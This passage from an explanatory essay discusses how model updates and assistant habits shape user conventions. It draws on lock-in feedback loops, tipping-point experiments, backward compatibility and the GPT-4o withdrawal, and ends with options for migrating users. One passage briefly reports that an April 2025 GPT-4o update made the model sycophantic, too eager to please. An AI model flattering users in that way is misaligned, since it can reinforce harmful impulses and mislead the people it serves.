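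The best time to vary is early. In the earlier example of fictitious play, after twenty sessions of small steps, the assistant had to do the whole task nine times to change the user's mind. After two such sessions, doing it once is enough, because one session in three is above the 2/7 threshold. The assistant could therefore show a new user both ways of working in her first week, then vary less once she has compared them. The introduction of a new model or a new kind of report is also a good time to vary, because the user has a reason to doubt that the old record still applies.

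The assistant shouldn't experiment when a mistake would be hard to undo or would harm someone else, as with payments, deletions and messages to clients. It also shouldn't experiment close to a deadline or when the user couldn't tell whether the result was wrong. Battu makes an exception for emergency response and other work in which people need to settle quickly on a proven procedure, and there the assistant should keep to that procedure. Experiments should never change the accuracy of answers, the checks before risky actions or whether the assistant follows an explicit instruction. Some users also need their routine to stay the same. For example, someone who uses a screen reader may have memorised the order in which the assistant presents results, and even an otherwise harmless rearrangement would make her relearn it.

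## Changing a convention that many users share

The analyst can leave a poor convention if her own assistant changes with her. But suppose a million people send the same model short instructions, and the developer trains the next version on what they send. A user who switches to full briefs changes about a millionth of the data, so the next version will still tend to work in small steps. The developer can change how the assistant works with every user in a single release, but it can't change how the users write their instructions, and most of them haven't asked for a change.

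### When a model learns from the people it advises

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model learns from its users while they learn from it. In the paper, "lock-in" means that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, but the mechanism is much like the one behind the analyst's note, with a whole population instead of one analyst.

In their mathematical model, one assistant and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, such as how long a brief the assistant can handle. Each user combines their own noisy measurements with the assistant's estimate, and the assistant combines all the users' estimates. The assistant gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's stated confidence a weight of λ₂, where 1 means full trust.

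The users treat the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They therefore count their evidence twice, and the assistant learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them. The group almost surely settles on a wrong value if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is how much of the users' confidence comes back to them after one trip through the assistant. When it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early measurements determine the result. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the left side at 1.1, and all ended at a wrong value. At 0.9, the estimates moved towards the truth.

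With one user and one assistant, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other more than itself. A single pair is therefore much less prone to this problem than a crowd. Even a very large crowd may avoid it, because Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to discount each voice more as a group grows.

"Wrong" here only means not exactly right. If 100 users make independent errors, their early average is fairly accurate, and the group could lock in a value close to the truth. The danger is greater when users share an error, for example because they all base their idea of what assistants can do on an older model that failed at long briefs.

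Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that summarised their opinions back to them. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were instructed how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the result shows that the loop can work this way, but not how often it does.

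### Evidence from real conversations

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics near the root and specific ones at the tips. Their main measure of diversity is

*D* = 1 − log(average of |*T*| / |*T*ᵤᵥ|) / log |*T*|

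where |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |*T*ᵤᵥ| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two concepts, *u* and *v*, picked at random from people's messages. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, *D* is 1 if every pair meets only at the root. If every pair meets within a branch of 100, the average ratio is 100 and *D* is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

The main analysis measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the slope of the trend changed suddenly when a new version replaced an old one, and found a downward turn at all three replacements they could study. When they repeated the test with five other measures, the results mostly agreed for two of the replacements, but for the third only one measure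 showed a significant fall. Among the most active 1% of users, replacements were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, and the association was significant on two.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as "partially supporting" their hypothesis and say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped. A new version might behave differently, for instance by handling political questions more cautiously, and people might then ask it different questions. That would change the trend in the same way even if the model had learned nothing from its users.

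A narrower range of topics is also not a poor convention, and the data don't show that people were unable to leave it. Still, a developer could use the same method to track how much users differ in the length of their first message or the number of turns per task, and check whether those differences shrink after each release. A developer can also give the new version to a random half of users first, which outside researchers can't do.

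### Tipping points in groups

If a convention depends on what most people do, a large enough minority might overturn it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, people met a random partner from their group and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added a few players of their own, who always used a different name.

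In five groups, these committed players made up at most 21% of the group, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra committed player was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a small minority can change a group's convention. In the model, people use whichever name has worked best in about their last twelve encounters. If 15% of the group uses the new name, the chance that a person meets it in at least seven of twelve encounters is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches then spreads the new name too. The necessary share is smaller when people have shorter memories, and Centola and colleagues stress that they don't expect 25% to hold everywhere.

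It doesn't hold for language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of identical models play a similar game, mostly with 24 agents that each had a record of their last five encounters. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% (about one agent) in a group of 48 copies of Llama 3 to 67% in a group of copies of Llama 2.

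The share depended on the name as well as the model. Groups often preferred one of two names even when the model chose evenly between them in its first round. The preference came from how the model responded to its record of earlier rounds. After two failed rounds, Llama 3.1 chose the letter M 85% of the time, but with the two letters swapped in the same record, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name even without any committed agents. These are old models, but developers should still be careful about testing an assistant's habits with single messages, because a preference may appear only over several turns.

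A developer can't use either the 25% figure or the 2% to 67% range to work out how many users have to change before the rest follow. In both experiments, any participant could meet any other, so each person who adopted the new name passed it on to others. Users of an assistant mostly interact with the assistant rather than with each other, so if a quarter of them write full briefs, the others may never find out.

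The payoffs also differ, because the names were equally good and took no effort to learn, whereas full briefs are better than short instructions but take practice. If a developer trains one way of working for everybody, the briefing game's threshold of 43% applies. When only 25% of messages are full briefs, the next version therefore keeps working in small steps, and the users who wrote the briefs keep scoring 1 per session and will probably give up.

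The developer can release the kind of flexible assistant described earlier, which does the whole task for the first person who sends a full brief. It doesn't have to wait for a tipping point, because it isn't a minority in any group of users.

### Why a more accurate update can make things worse

Developers already change every user-assistant pair at once when they replace a model, and the users often have no say. A better model should help them, but each user has learned where the old one goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new errors are on elderly patients, so she accepts mistakes she has no reason to look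 for.

They measure this with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Retraining doesn't ensure a high score. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

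To test how this affects a team, they had people work with an AI that labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. People could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The AI began at 80% accuracy, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, people had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 objects, its accuracy rose to 85%.

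Suppose a player has learned exactly when the AI is wrong and accepts its label on the 80 of every 100 objects it gets right.

| | Right among the 80 she accepts | Wrong among the 80 | Earnings | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 | – |
| After, with no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 | 1 |
| After, with all 15 errors among those 80 | 65 | 15 | $0.20 | 0.81 |

If the update adds no new errors, she can raise her earnings to $3.40 by learning which five additional objects to trust. In the last row, the AI is more accurate, but she loses nearly all her earnings until she notices and relearns. The table shows a worst case, but the experiment's results went in the same direction. People whose AI became more accurate but made new errors did worse than people whose AI never improved, while updates without new errors helped.

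The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose is to retrain with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the cases that the old version got right)

Raising λ increases the penalty for new errors. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

Compatibility is harder to measure for an assistant that writes reports, because there is no single right answer. A developer could rerun users' common requests, with their permission, and check whether the new results are acceptable where users accepted the old ones. The developer would need more than the average score, because even at 0.98, the remaining 2% could all fall on one kind of task that users no longer check.

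Perfect compatibility also has a drawback, since it leaves poor conventions in place. The analyst's short instructions would work as well as before, so she would have no reason to try anything else. The update makes a better convention available, but the developer still has to tell people about it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented forced change came on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) called the result "a product and trust crisis". That weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would come back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman also promised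 "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and because they liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said newer models now gave users more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

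That figure probably understates how much people wanted the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers (*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, The Decoder, 2026). If one user in twenty could choose it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Two studies of #keep4o posts describe what the protesters felt they had lost. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical uses, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to talk about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), though this is only an association. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March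 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together.

The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. This is also not a clear case of escape from a poor convention, because the protesters thought the old arrangement was better and OpenAI had its own reasons for running fewer models. But the posts do show that some people had adapted how they worked to one model's behaviour and couldn't simply carry those habits over to its successor.

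The first removal came without a transition period and lasted only days. The second followed six months of continued access and 15 days' notice, and OpenAI did not reverse it. The notice may not be the reason, because the replacement models had also changed and most users had already moved. Nor did the notice prevent protest, since Wu found that posting peaked around the second removal. Some users tried to build substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

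Fifteen days is also short notice for occasional work. Someone who writes a monthly report might not write one between the announcement and the removal. A user who moved to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI said it had improved in response to feedback about GPT-4o, would soon have had to move again, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on March 11, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

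### Ways to move a user base

Developers have several gentler options than overnight removal. They differ in how many people they reach and how much they disrupt.

| Method | Disruption | Reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New default with opt-out | Moderate, and brief for people who switch back | High | Products use it, but without published comparisons of how users fare |
| Opt-in trial | Low | Low, mostly keen users | Studies of ordinary software favour it over forced changes |
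| Parallel versions | Low while both remain | Depends on which is the default | GPT-4o shows demand for it, but not its effects |
| Staged rollout | High for a few people at first | High in the end | Can produce good evidence if the order is random |
| Advance notice | Doesn't reduce the change itself, but allows preparation | Everyone who reads it | Software researchers recommend it; untested for assistants |

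The closest comparison is research on ordinary software. Studies that Lai reviews link mandatory interface changes to stress, hostile comments and calls to quit, while opt-in changes with clear settings help people adapt by preserving their sense of control. Wu cites research on programming interfaces that recommends marking a feature as outdated before removing it, and telling developers what to use instead. But programmers can test their code against the replacement, while an assistant's user may have no written record of what she relied on.

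An opt-in trial would leave most poor conventions in place, because the people who are most stuck are probably the least likely to volunteer. A new default reaches them, and the scores in the briefing game show why users should be able to return to the old convention. Suppose an assistant starts doing whole tasks for everybody, and each user has twelve sessions over the next year. A user who stays with the old convention scores 36, compared with 60 for one who adopts the new convention immediately.

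- **Most people adapt.** 60% start writing full briefs immediately. The others score 0 for five sessions before they learn, or switch back after one session if they can. The average is 50 without a way back and 49.2 with one.
- **Few people adapt.** 20% start writing full briefs immediately and the others never do. The average is 12 without a way back and 38.4 with one.

An opt-in trial that 5% of users join would average 37.2 whether the developer is right or wrong about its users. Letting users return to the old convention lowers the average by less than a point if the developer is right and raises it by more than 26 points if the developer is wrong. Anthropic kept a way to return when it changed Claude Code's default, by not switching users who had already chosen a different setting.

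Keeping the old version available alongside the new one gives people time to compare them. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an arrangement in which organisations get the newest models by default but can turn on some older ones for a limited period. To be useful, the old version has to stay the same. In September 2025, while subscribers could still select GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation. Someone comparing the two models could have been judging the wrong one.

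A staged rollout mainly protects the people who haven't received the change yet. It could help with faults like the one in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the company didn't catch the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update on April 28. The withdrawal also forced a change on users, but it was justified because the update could reinforce harmful impulses and few people had had time to build routines around it. When the change is to a convention, a small first stage can mislead in the same way as an A/B test. Colleagues who share prompts should also get the change together, or a brief that works for one will fail for another.

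For a change like the move to full briefs, the developer could start with an opt-in trial to find out what goes wrong, then release the new way of working to randomly chosen teams, and make it the default once those teams do better after a few weeks of practice. The old way should stay available long enough for people to repeat their usual tasks several times, which means at least three months for monthly reports. In the notice, the developer should tell users what to do differently as well as what is changing, and the assistant could draft each user's first brief from past requests, as it did for the analyst.
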